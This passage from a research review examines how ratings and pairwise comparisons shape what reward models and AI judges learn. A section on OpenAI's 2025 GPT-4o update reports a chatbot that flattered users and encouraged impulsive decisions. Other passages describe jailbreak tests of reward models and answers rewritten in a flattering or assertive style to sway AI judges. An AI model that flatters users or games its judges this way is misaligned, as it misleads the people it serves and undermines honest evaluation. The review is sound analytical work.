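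Mixing evaluation modes can change whether a reward model prefers S or J. J wins 69% of the side-by-side comparisons. Suppose the developer also has pairs built from separate ratings, and the ratings vary enough for J to come out ahead in 21% of those pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the separate values. In an even mixture, J wins about 45% of the time, so the reward model prefers S. The preference switches from J to S once about 40% of the pairs come from ratings. The even mixture also implies a weight on depth of about 2.5, although judges use a weight of 1 or 4, depending on the evaluation mode. The values the model learns therefore depend partly on how much of each kind of data the developer happened to have.

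Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still matches the average values if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Evaluation mode doesn't meet that condition in this example, because switching from separate to joint evaluation adds 0.6 to the value of S and 2.7 to the value of J.

The two loss functions also combine conflicting judgments differently. A model fitted to ratings with squared error learns the average, which reflects how strongly people feel, while comparisons mostly record how many people prefer each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, is vital to a minority of users and a slight nuisance to the rest. Suppose it is worth 10 points to 20% of users and -1 point to the other 80%.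 Its average value is +1.2 points, so a model trained on accurate ratings would favour including it. But 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out, and so would a model trained on them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

They also tested the effects of hidden context with a real dataset, HH-RLHF, in which annotators chose the more helpful response for half of the pairs and the more harmless one for the rest. They tested each reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The middle column shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

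| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model learns a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues detected the mixture by training a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when it was trained on the pooled data.

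A similar drop might alert a developer to a mixture of evaluation modes, but not to a bias that affects all of the labels. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper about annotators' biases, proves that a model can absorb a bias that all annotators share into its scores, but cannot absorb the differences between annotators. By analogy, if all judges saw one response at a time, the low weight on depth would look like a consistent preference. The data would contain fewer contradictions than data from a mixture of modes, but the weights from separate judgments would be no closer to what people value.

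### How a reward model supplies a yardstick

The comparison model scores J without a second response to compare it with, just like a judge in separate evaluation. But it still gives depth a weight of 4, because it learned that weight in training. Each time a judge chose a deeper response over a shallower one, training raised the scores of responses with similar signs of depth. The judges needed a second response to tell whether the first was deep, but the model can score depth from a single response if it can detect those signs in the text.

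The comparison model's training data provide a reference for judging depth, much as one sentence told Hsee's students the range of distortion among CD changers. The ratings model may have been trained on the same responses, but the judges who labeled them had no such reference, so the model learned to give depth little weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile among all possible responses, or simply its percentile if the hidden context never changes. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks a single response by how many of the alternatives it would beat, even though none of them is present.

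*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the scores themselves for one common way of collecting data. For each prompt, a language model writes $N$ responses and a judge picks the best, which becomes the chosen response. In the simplest version, the rejected response is another random sample from the same language model. If no single response is very likely, the result simplifies to

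$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $F$ is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than $y$, and $c$ is the unknown constant for the prompt. With $N = 2$, a response at the 90th percentile scores about 0.59 more than one at the 50th.

The gap between two responses depends on how many others fall between them. This resembles the finding that people judge the same difference as larger when they know that the range is narrow. The gaps also change when a developer changes the language model that writes the responses. An answer at the 60th percentile for a strong language model might be at the 99th for a weak one. By the formula with $N = 2$, the gap between the 99th percentile and the best response is only 0.01. A reward model trained on a weak language model's answers may therefore barely distinguish good from excellent answers by a stronger one.

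## Experiments that collected both kinds of feedback

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether ratings and comparisons of AI responses agree. The two formats gave different answers for about 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved ties, and random error could explain much of the rest. The reward models they trained are better evidence that a developer's choice of format affects which values a reward model learns, but the training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, not from people.

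The language models in the study are all very old now. Alpaca-7B, a small model from early 2023, wrote the responses, which averaged under 50 words. The study used 500 pairs of responses and 26 workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other 13 compared pairs. The researchers collected four ratings per response and four comparisons per pair.

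The researchers used three of the four labels to check whether the formats agreed. They averaged the three ratings of each response, rounded the result to a whole number and counted the response with the higher number as preferred. For comparisons, they took the majority verdict. The table gives percentages of all 500 pairs.

| | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
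|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison: equal** | 13.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| **Comparison: response 1** | 12.4% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| **Comparison: response 2** | 15.1% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 37.1% |

The formats agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6% of pairs. The other 59.4%, the "60% disagreement", is mostly pairs where one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs.

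| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, among pairs with a winner in both formats | 34% | 38% |

People can consistently give two responses the same rating and still prefer one in a direct comparison, since both can deserve a 6 even though one is slightly better. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and people often gave the top score of 7, so many pairs were bound to tie. Rounding the averages made ties even more likely. In the comparison task, by contrast, the "equal" button came with an instruction to use it sparingly.

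Opposite winners are more serious, because a reward model trained on one format would learn to prefer the response that lost in the other. They occurred in about a third of the pairs where both formats had a winner. If judgments in the two formats were unrelated, the share would have been about half.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

People also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues report that a fourth worker's comparison agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point whenever only one of the two labels was "equal". The 40.6% agreement between ratings and comparisons doesn't include these half points. With them, it rises to 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, so ratings matched comparisons about as well as one worker's comparison matched other workers' comparisons. Both figures are not far above the roughly 56% that unrelated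 labels would score with as many ties as these ratings and comparisons.

The two figures are still not quite comparable, because the 62.7% involves a single worker and the 63.1% involves two groups of three, whose combined labels should be less noisy. A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that individual workers called as many pairs equal as the majority did and that their ties fell at random. Under those assumptions, the 62.7% means that a single worker sided with the majority about two thirds of the time when both had a winner.

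Workers who each pick the better response 75% of the time would produce that result. A majority of three such workers would pick it 84% of the time, and two such majorities would disagree on about 26% of pairs ($2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16$). The actual figure was 34%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so noise could account for most of the opposite winners. It may account for more than this estimate suggests, because taking a majority helps less on pairs where each worker is almost equally likely to pick either response. The rest could come from the evaluation mode, the change of scale, or ratings being noisier than comparisons.

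The two responses' ratings were closer in pairs where the formats picked opposite winners, differing by an average of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 where the formats agreed. A single worker's rating typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, almost as much as the responses differed from each other. But a real effect of evaluation mode would also show up mainly in close pairs, because joint and separate judgments can favor different options only when the options' advantages nearly balance.

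Even the same person giving the same kind of feedback twice is not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 side-by-side comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better.

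Bansal and colleagues used separate groups of workers for the two formats, so differences between people probably added to the disagreement too. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, collected scores, checklists and explicit rankings from the same experts. An expert's explicit ranking matched the rankings implied by their own scores and checklists better than it matched other experts' rankings. The correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was only 0.29.

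### Side-by-side ratings

Part of the disagreement could come from the change of evaluation scale, which was enough to reverse preferences in Nowlis and Simonson's experiment with household products. In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues describe a test that keeps the scale the same. Workers rated each response from 1 to 7, as in the original ratings, but saw both responses together. The preferences derived from these new ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings for 58% of the 500 pairs.

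That is almost the same as the 59.4% for comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses. They may be right, but the test lacks a baseline. A second group of workers rating the responses one at a time might also have disagreed with the first group for 58% of pairs, in which case seeing both responses would have made no difference. Ratings varied so much between workers that this baseline would certainly have been high. The 58% also includes an unreported number of ties.

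Song and colleagues' translation study separates mode from scale more clearly. The translators marked errors in translations shown alone and side by side. In a third task, they saw two translations and said only which was better and by how much. The table shows how well the translators agreed about which translation was better, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

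| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, picking the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For English–German, translators agreed considerably more when they saw both translations, but only if they also marked errors. When they just picked the better translation, they agreed about as well as when they worked on one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that picking the better translation is harder because it means weighing accuracy, style and everything else at once. The Chinese–English differences are too small to conclude much from.

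Marking errors in one translation and picking the better of two differ in both mode and scale, and the results of these two tasks agreed least on which translation of a passage was better. This suggests that mode and scale each contribute to the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Some of the benefits of comparisons may therefore come from letting people see both options, not just from letting them choose.

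### Which format rewards dense answers

For a reward model, random disagreement between the two formats matters less than a consistent difference in the qualities people favor in each. Bansal and colleagues' paper gives contradictory accounts of this difference. The abstract says that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing responses. The body describes an example in which people who compared responses favored one for its density, while people who rated it marked it down.

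The researchers asked workers to explain their labels for 50 pairs, and the published explanations support the body of the paper. In the main example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and naming each person once. One response was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges. The other was a longer story about two people sharing an orange, which ended by revealing the answer. Neither response contained a blank.

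Two of the three workers who compared the story with the short question preferred the story, and one called the question "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who saw only one of the two gave the story 1 or 2 out of 7 and the short question 4 or 5. Those who rated the story listed the rules it had broken.

In a second example of the same pattern, Alpaca had written two summaries of a passage about the video game series Age of Empires. All three workers who compared them chose the more detailed one because it was more informative. But its average rating was 4, compared with 5 for the other. One worker who rated it complained that it just copied the passage, and another that it didn't summarize anything. None of the workers who compared the summaries mentioned either problem.

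Both examples fit the evaluability hypothesis. A reader can tell that a response breaks a rule without seeing another response, but detail is more impressive next to a less detailed response. Still, the researchers selected these examples, and the ratings and comparisons came from different people.

Across the full dataset, people did not generally favor longer answers in either format. In the compared pairs, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated responses were no longer than lower-rated ones. Length is only a crude measure of density, but neither the abstract's claim nor the opposite one has much support beyond a few examples. Responses this short may also have had too little depth for anyone to reward.

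Ratings and comparisons agreed when one response was plainly wrong. When asked for Manchester United's leading goal scorer, Alpaca named Wayne Rooney in one response and "Sir. Ralph Chapman" in the other. All three workers who compared the answers chose Rooney, and the average ratings were 7 for Rooney and 1 for Chapman. One of the workers mentioned checking Google, and someone who looks up a fact can judge each response without seeing the other.

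### What the trained reward models chose

Random labeling errors tend to average out when a reward model learns from thousands of labels. If ratings and comparisons reflect the same values, reward models trained on each should therefore choose similar responses. Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels for training, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo's, training one reward model on its ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions.

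People judged the chosen responses against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they compared the two answers directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The ratings-trained model's choices won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's choices won 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately, the two models' choices did about equally well. The ratings-trained model's were 5.0 points better than a random response, and the comparison-trained model's were 4.3 points better.

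The researchers repeated the experiment in several other ways. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead over the ratings-trained model, in percentage points. A negative number means the ratings-trained model did better.

| Experiment | Judge | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, main experiment | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best-of-64, a different kind of reward model | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +3.4 | −5.7 |
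| Same, with the comparison loss for both | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca retrained on the chosen responses | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +1.3 | −1.0 |

Each kind of reward model did better when the judge used the feedback format the model was trained on. With 553 instructions, chance could easily produce gaps of 3 points, and even the 5.9-point gap is only about two standard errors. The consistent pattern is more convincing than any single row, although the experiments are not independent because they share instructions and labels.

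The third row helps explain the pattern. The researchers turned the ratings into pairs, discarded the 57% that were tied, and trained both reward models with the comparison loss. The ratings-trained model still did better when judged by ratings, so the difference comes from the labels, not the loss function. But the labels differ in both scale and mode, so it isn't clear which matters.

In the last three rows, GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluated the models that had learned from its labels. Those rows show that it applied somewhat different standards in the two formats, and that the reward models learned those standards. Only the first row involves human judgments. In that row, the comparison-trained model had a clear advantage in one format and no clear disadvantage in the other. Nobody in this study trained one reward model on human ratings and another on human comparisons, which would be the most direct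 test of whether people's separate and joint judgments teach different values.

The comparison-trained model improved on Alpaca by 11.2 points when people compared answers, but by 4.3 points when people rated them. A team that both trains and tests with comparisons could easily overestimate how much better the model's answers will seem to users who see only one at a time.

### When both labels come from the same view

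NVIDIA researchers later trained reward models on human ratings and comparisons of the same responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then released the comparisons that annotators had made of the same pairs alongside the ratings.

In this experiment, annotators saw a prompt and both responses, rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and then said which was better and by how much. The *HelpSteer2* paper explains that they rated the two responses one after the other so that their scores would reflect any difference between them. The ratings are therefore much closer to joint evaluation than to separate evaluation. The experiment tests the effect of the scale and the loss function, and can't show what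 would happen if annotators saw only one response.

The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. Comparisons added some detail, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

This is far more agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but the evaluation mode is only one possible reason. The same people gave both labels in one sitting and probably tried to be consistent. The researchers also kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped about 10% of pairs because annotators disagreed too much.

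The comparison guidelines also left less room for personal judgment. Annotators had to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and prefer the shorter response, all else being equal. They also had to search the internet when they were unsure about a fact. People with such explicit instructions on how to weigh qualities may be less affected by whether they see a second response.

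Wang and colleagues trained several versions of a reward model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The score is roughly the percentage of pairs in which the reward model rates that response higher.

| Labels and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
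| Comparisons, loss weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether annotators called the winner slightly better, better or much better. With this weighting, training on comparisons worked about as well as training on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format and the loss function don't matter much as long as training uses all the information in the labels. One would expect this result if judges who see both responses express the same values in either format.

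RewardBench is not very sensitive to differences in values. Many of its pairs contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, or refusing an unsafe request with complying. Two reward models that weight clarity and depth very differently could therefore get the same score.

The *HelpSteer2* ratings also provide some evidence about evaluation mode, but it is unreliable. Annotators had to rate the responses to a prompt one after the other, which the earlier HelpSteer dataset had not required. Between the two datasets, the correlation of helpfulness with correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while its correlation with coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50 and with verbosity from 0.26 to 0.06. A shift towards joint evaluation could have this effect, because correctness is hard to judge and coherence is easy. But the newer responses also came from better models and were nearly all coherent, and Wang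 and colleagues favor the explanation that coherence could therefore no longer account for much of the variation in helpfulness.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control tasks with a known true reward, such as making a robot walk or a car merge into traffic. A program, rather than human judges, used that reward to generate ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of feedback about groups of similar situations. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind and used each model to train an agent.

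Several kinds of feedback gave competitive results. Feedback about groups of situations generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. So the form of the labels can affect training even when every label reflects the same values. The simulation can't show an effect of evaluation mode, because the program calculated its ratings and comparisons from the same numbers.

### Paintings and charts

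*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched test with people, because the same experts rated and compared the same paintings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, with each expert judging 50 paintings of one type. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs on each criterion.

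The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (an average of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from ratings (0.697). Comparisons produced higher agreement for 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

Part of the higher agreement in comparisons could come from the coarseness of the rating scale. A 1–5 scale can sort 50 paintings into only five levels, while each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality. Comparisons still did better when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgments, but the rating scale still had only five levels. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the experts valued different things in the two formats, since they may have had the same taste in both and expressed it more precisely in comparisons.

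The researchers also trained a vision-language model on its own judgments of paintings. The correlation between its rankings and the experts' was 0.504 before training, 0.557 after training on its own ratings, and 0.628 after training on its own comparisons. But the experts' final ranking came mainly from their comparisons, so this test favored a model trained on comparisons.

*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) also collected both kinds of feedback but did not compare them. Ten volunteers saw 24 pairs of charts. They first rated each chart separately for readability, precision and attractiveness, then saw both together and chose one or said they had no preference. The researchers included the ratings only to get volunteers thinking about these qualities, and left analyzing them for future work. The ratings could show whether, for example,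 attractiveness predicts separate ratings of precision better than it predicts the final choice. But volunteers always rated the charts before choosing, so their choices may partly reflect their ratings.

### Thumbs-up data and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of user feedback making a chatbot's behavior worse. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

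OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

A thumbs up is a separate judgment, so evaluation mode may have contributed. Praise is pleasant even with no other answer to compare, but a user who sees only a flattering answer may not realize what a more candid one would have told them. If this is right, users would have found the flattery less appealing had they seen both answers.

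The case is weak evidence for that account. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks several changes contributed together. OpenAI doesn't say whether its main reward signal came from comparisons. Most importantly, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before launch and measured, among other things, which responses they preferred in side-by-side comparisons. The overall results looked good. OpenAI doesn't report the comparison results separately, but they evidently didn't raise enough concern to stop the launch.

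OpenAI first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, side-by-side comparisons might have had the same weakness, because a user choosing between a supportive answer and a critical one decides just as quickly, before knowing which advice will turn out better.

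Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Their long experience of how the model was supposed to behave may have given them a standard for judging it that a user would not get from seeing a second answer.

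## When the judge is itself a language model

Developers now get much of their training feedback from AI judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' responses. A judge can rate one response at a time (pointwise judging) or compare two (pairwise judging). Unlike a human annotator, an AI judge normally has no memory of the responses it rated earlier, so its pointwise ratings are a purer form of separate evaluation than a human's.

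### Rating gains and losses alone and together

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked language models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers show how a model's reported feelings vary with the sum, but not whether it has feelings.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated 40 monetary gains and losses under three conditions: each in a separate prompt, all in one prompt, or one at a time with their earlier ratings in view. In the last condition, each model was like a human annotator with a perfect memory.

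The researchers summarized the ratings of gains with the formula

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho},$$

where $x$ is the amount in pounds, $\beta$ is the rating of a £1 gain, and the exponent $\rho$ measures how quickly ratings grow with the amount. If $\rho = 1$, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If $\rho = 0.2$, doubling the amount raises the rating by only 15%. Losses have their own $\beta$ and $\rho$. The table gives the exponents.

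| Model and outcome | Rated alone | Earlier ratings in view | Rated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The fitted formula puts Kimi K2.5's ratings at 13 for a £0.20 win and 30 for a £12 win when the model was shown each sum alone, and at 1 and 50 when it was shown all the sums together. The exponents rose in the same order when the researchers replaced the gambles with stock prices.

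The students in Hsee and colleagues' study were similarly insensitive to an exam score until they learned the range of scores. But their ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, while the models rated even tiny gains highly. A model can tell a gain from a loss without any comparison, so zero probably acts as a reference point, with ratings jumping at zero and changing little beyond it.

This is a change in sensitivity, not a joint–separate reversal, because the fitted ratings rise with the size of the gain in every condition. It could still affect decisions if a system adds ratings up. In Kimi K2.5's separate ratings, two £1 wins total 37 points and one £10 win gets 29. In its joint ratings, the two £1 wins total 9 points and the £10 win gets 42.

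Rating everything together also changed the form of the answer from a single number to a long list, which might itself encourage a model to spread its ratings out. However, the exponents also rose in the condition with earlier ratings in view, which avoids that problem. GPT-5 nano's joint results need some caution because it rated a £1 gain at only about 1.6, close to the amount itself. The researchers checked for faults such as ratings that merely repeat the amount, and flagged more than a negligible number of answers in this condition, but removing those answers did not change the conclusions.

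### Dressing up the losing answer

The models were supposed to be judging money, so greater sensitivity to it looks like an improvement. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that comparison can also make AI judges more sensitive to features they should ignore, which it calls distractors.

Four open-weight models judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from several chatbots. Another model, instructed not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The table shows how often the rewritten answer won, averaged over the three styles.

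| Judge | Verdict from separate 1–7 ratings | Verdict from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of pointwise ones. The three styles had almost the same effect.

Some of these flips may not be mistakes. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and the instructions for the assertive version asked for an answer that would "demonstrate deep expertise", so some rewritten answers may really have been better. The researchers also did not report a control in which they rewrote the losing answer neutrally, and a neutral rewrite might have flipped some close pairs too.

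Their other experiment is more convincing because the correct verdicts were known. Each of 400 prompts contained three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and software could check whether an answer followed them. The researchers told the judges to consider only these instructions. When two answers followed them equally well, separate ratings produced a tie 85–93% of the time. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although they were allowed to, and tended to favor the answer with the distractor.

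A judge that gave every answer a 6 would also be unaffected by distractors, so stability alone doesn't show good judgment. Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions, then made those answers more assertive. With the two larger judges, separate ratings identified the answer that followed the instructions about as reliably as before. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions.

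Formatting rules are unusually well suited to separate judging. A judge can count an answer's paragraphs without seeing another answer, so comparing two answers adds little except a difference in style.

### Adversarial pairs and ordinary pairs

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the better format depends on the answers. It tested AI judges on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction, and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people's verdicts.

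| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four judges did better with separate scores on the adversarial pairs and with comparisons on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons of adversarial pairs were right less often than random guesses, so the impressive-looking answers must have misled it. For GPT-4o, the difference on adversarial pairs was only 1.9 points, or six pairs out of 319, which could easily be due to chance.

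The table leaves out a fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, because the paper's figures for it conflict. One of the paper's tables gives its pairwise accuracy on adversarial pairs as 48.6%. Another gives 61.4%, which is also its pointwise accuracy in the first table. Separate scoring was therefore either about 13 points more accurate than joint judgment for this judge or equally accurate. On ordinary pairs, a chart shows this judge doing 12.6 points better with separate scoring, while the other four did better with joint judgment. The same chart puts GPT-4o's gap on ordinary pairs at 15.1 points, but the table's figures imply 17.1.

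Ties put separate scoring at a disadvantage on the ordinary pairs. The judges gave whole-number scores there, and a tie counted as an error whenever people had preferred one answer. For the adversarial pairs, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigned to it. This produces fractional scores, which rarely tie.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the weighted scores on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, which has no ties. Comparisons still did better, by 12.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.3 for GPT-4, 4.2 for GPT-4o mini and 3.6 for GPT-4o. The pairs differ from those in the table, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but coarse scores probably explain much of GPT-4o's 17-point gap on MT-Bench.

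The researchers had a judge explain its comparisons, then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose, so comparison had not simply hidden the faults in adversarial answers.

In one case, the instruction asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed about a dozen applications. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them, it chose the list, citing its breadth. When it first assessed each answer alone, as part of a method that combines the two formats, it criticized the list for giving more than one example. Some people in Bansal and colleagues' study made the same kind of choice when they compared Alpaca's answers.

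### When a tie hides a real difference

Ties were the correct verdict in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, but in ordinary use two answers with the same score often differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena questions, once by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two, and measured both sets of judgments against reference scores that came with the data.

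| | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures success at choosing the better answer in each pair, on a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, which left most pairs tied. When it compared the answers in 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally but that had different reference scores, it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not record.

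The advantage did not hold on every task. When Landesberg had judges pick the best of four answers and accounted for the extra comparisons, separate scoring did better for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5. The reference scores are also only a stand-in for quality, so a judge can agree with them and still disagree with users.

When a language model scores two answers almost equally, its choice between them can be more or less random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, and GPT-4.1 mini's by 0.36. Both models still picked winners when they compared the answers, but for many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

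Neither format has a general advantage in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026). Several models gave every reply to hate speech the same score, which made their separate judgments useless for ranking. But when Qwen2.5 72B varied its scores for coherence, they matched human preferences better than its comparisons did. Agreement was 0.35 for the scores and 0.25 for the comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

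### Sensitive to any visible difference

These results are consistent with each other if comparing answers makes an AI judge more responsive to any difference it can see, whether or not it matters. The judge can then detect that one answer covers slightly more ground than another, an advantage that whole-number ratings would round away. But when the answers differ only in how confident they sound, the judge can prefer one for its tone, while separate ratings would correctly produce a tie.

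Comparing answers therefore helps when visible differences between them usually reflect real differences in quality, as in most ordinary pairs, but does harm when someone has written the answers so that they don't. Training a model on an AI judge's comparisons can make its answers more like these misleading ones, even if nobody intends it.

The distractor results are hard to reconcile with the evaluability hypothesis. Tone seems easy to judge from one answer, so the hypothesis suggests tone should count for less, relative to other qualities, in joint evaluation. A judge may be able to tell that an answer is confident but need a second answer to tell how confident. Or a change in tone may be too small to equal a full point on the rating scale, so it affects ratings only when an answer is already close to the next score up.

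The second possibility concerns the evaluation scale rather than the mode. Tripathi, Jeong and Landesberg all compared separate numerical scores with side-by-side verdicts, so they changed the scale and the mode together, as Bansal and colleagues did. Marks and Vollberg used the same numerical scale in both modes, so their study is the clearest evidence that the mode itself affects a language model's judgments. A test of distractors would also have to keep the scale fixed.

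### Effects of order

In pairwise judging, the order of the answers often changes an AI judge's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order changed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges were inconsistent 31% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge was inconsistent 24% of the time.

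The direction of position bias varies by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which swapping two summaries changed the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker lean towards the second position.

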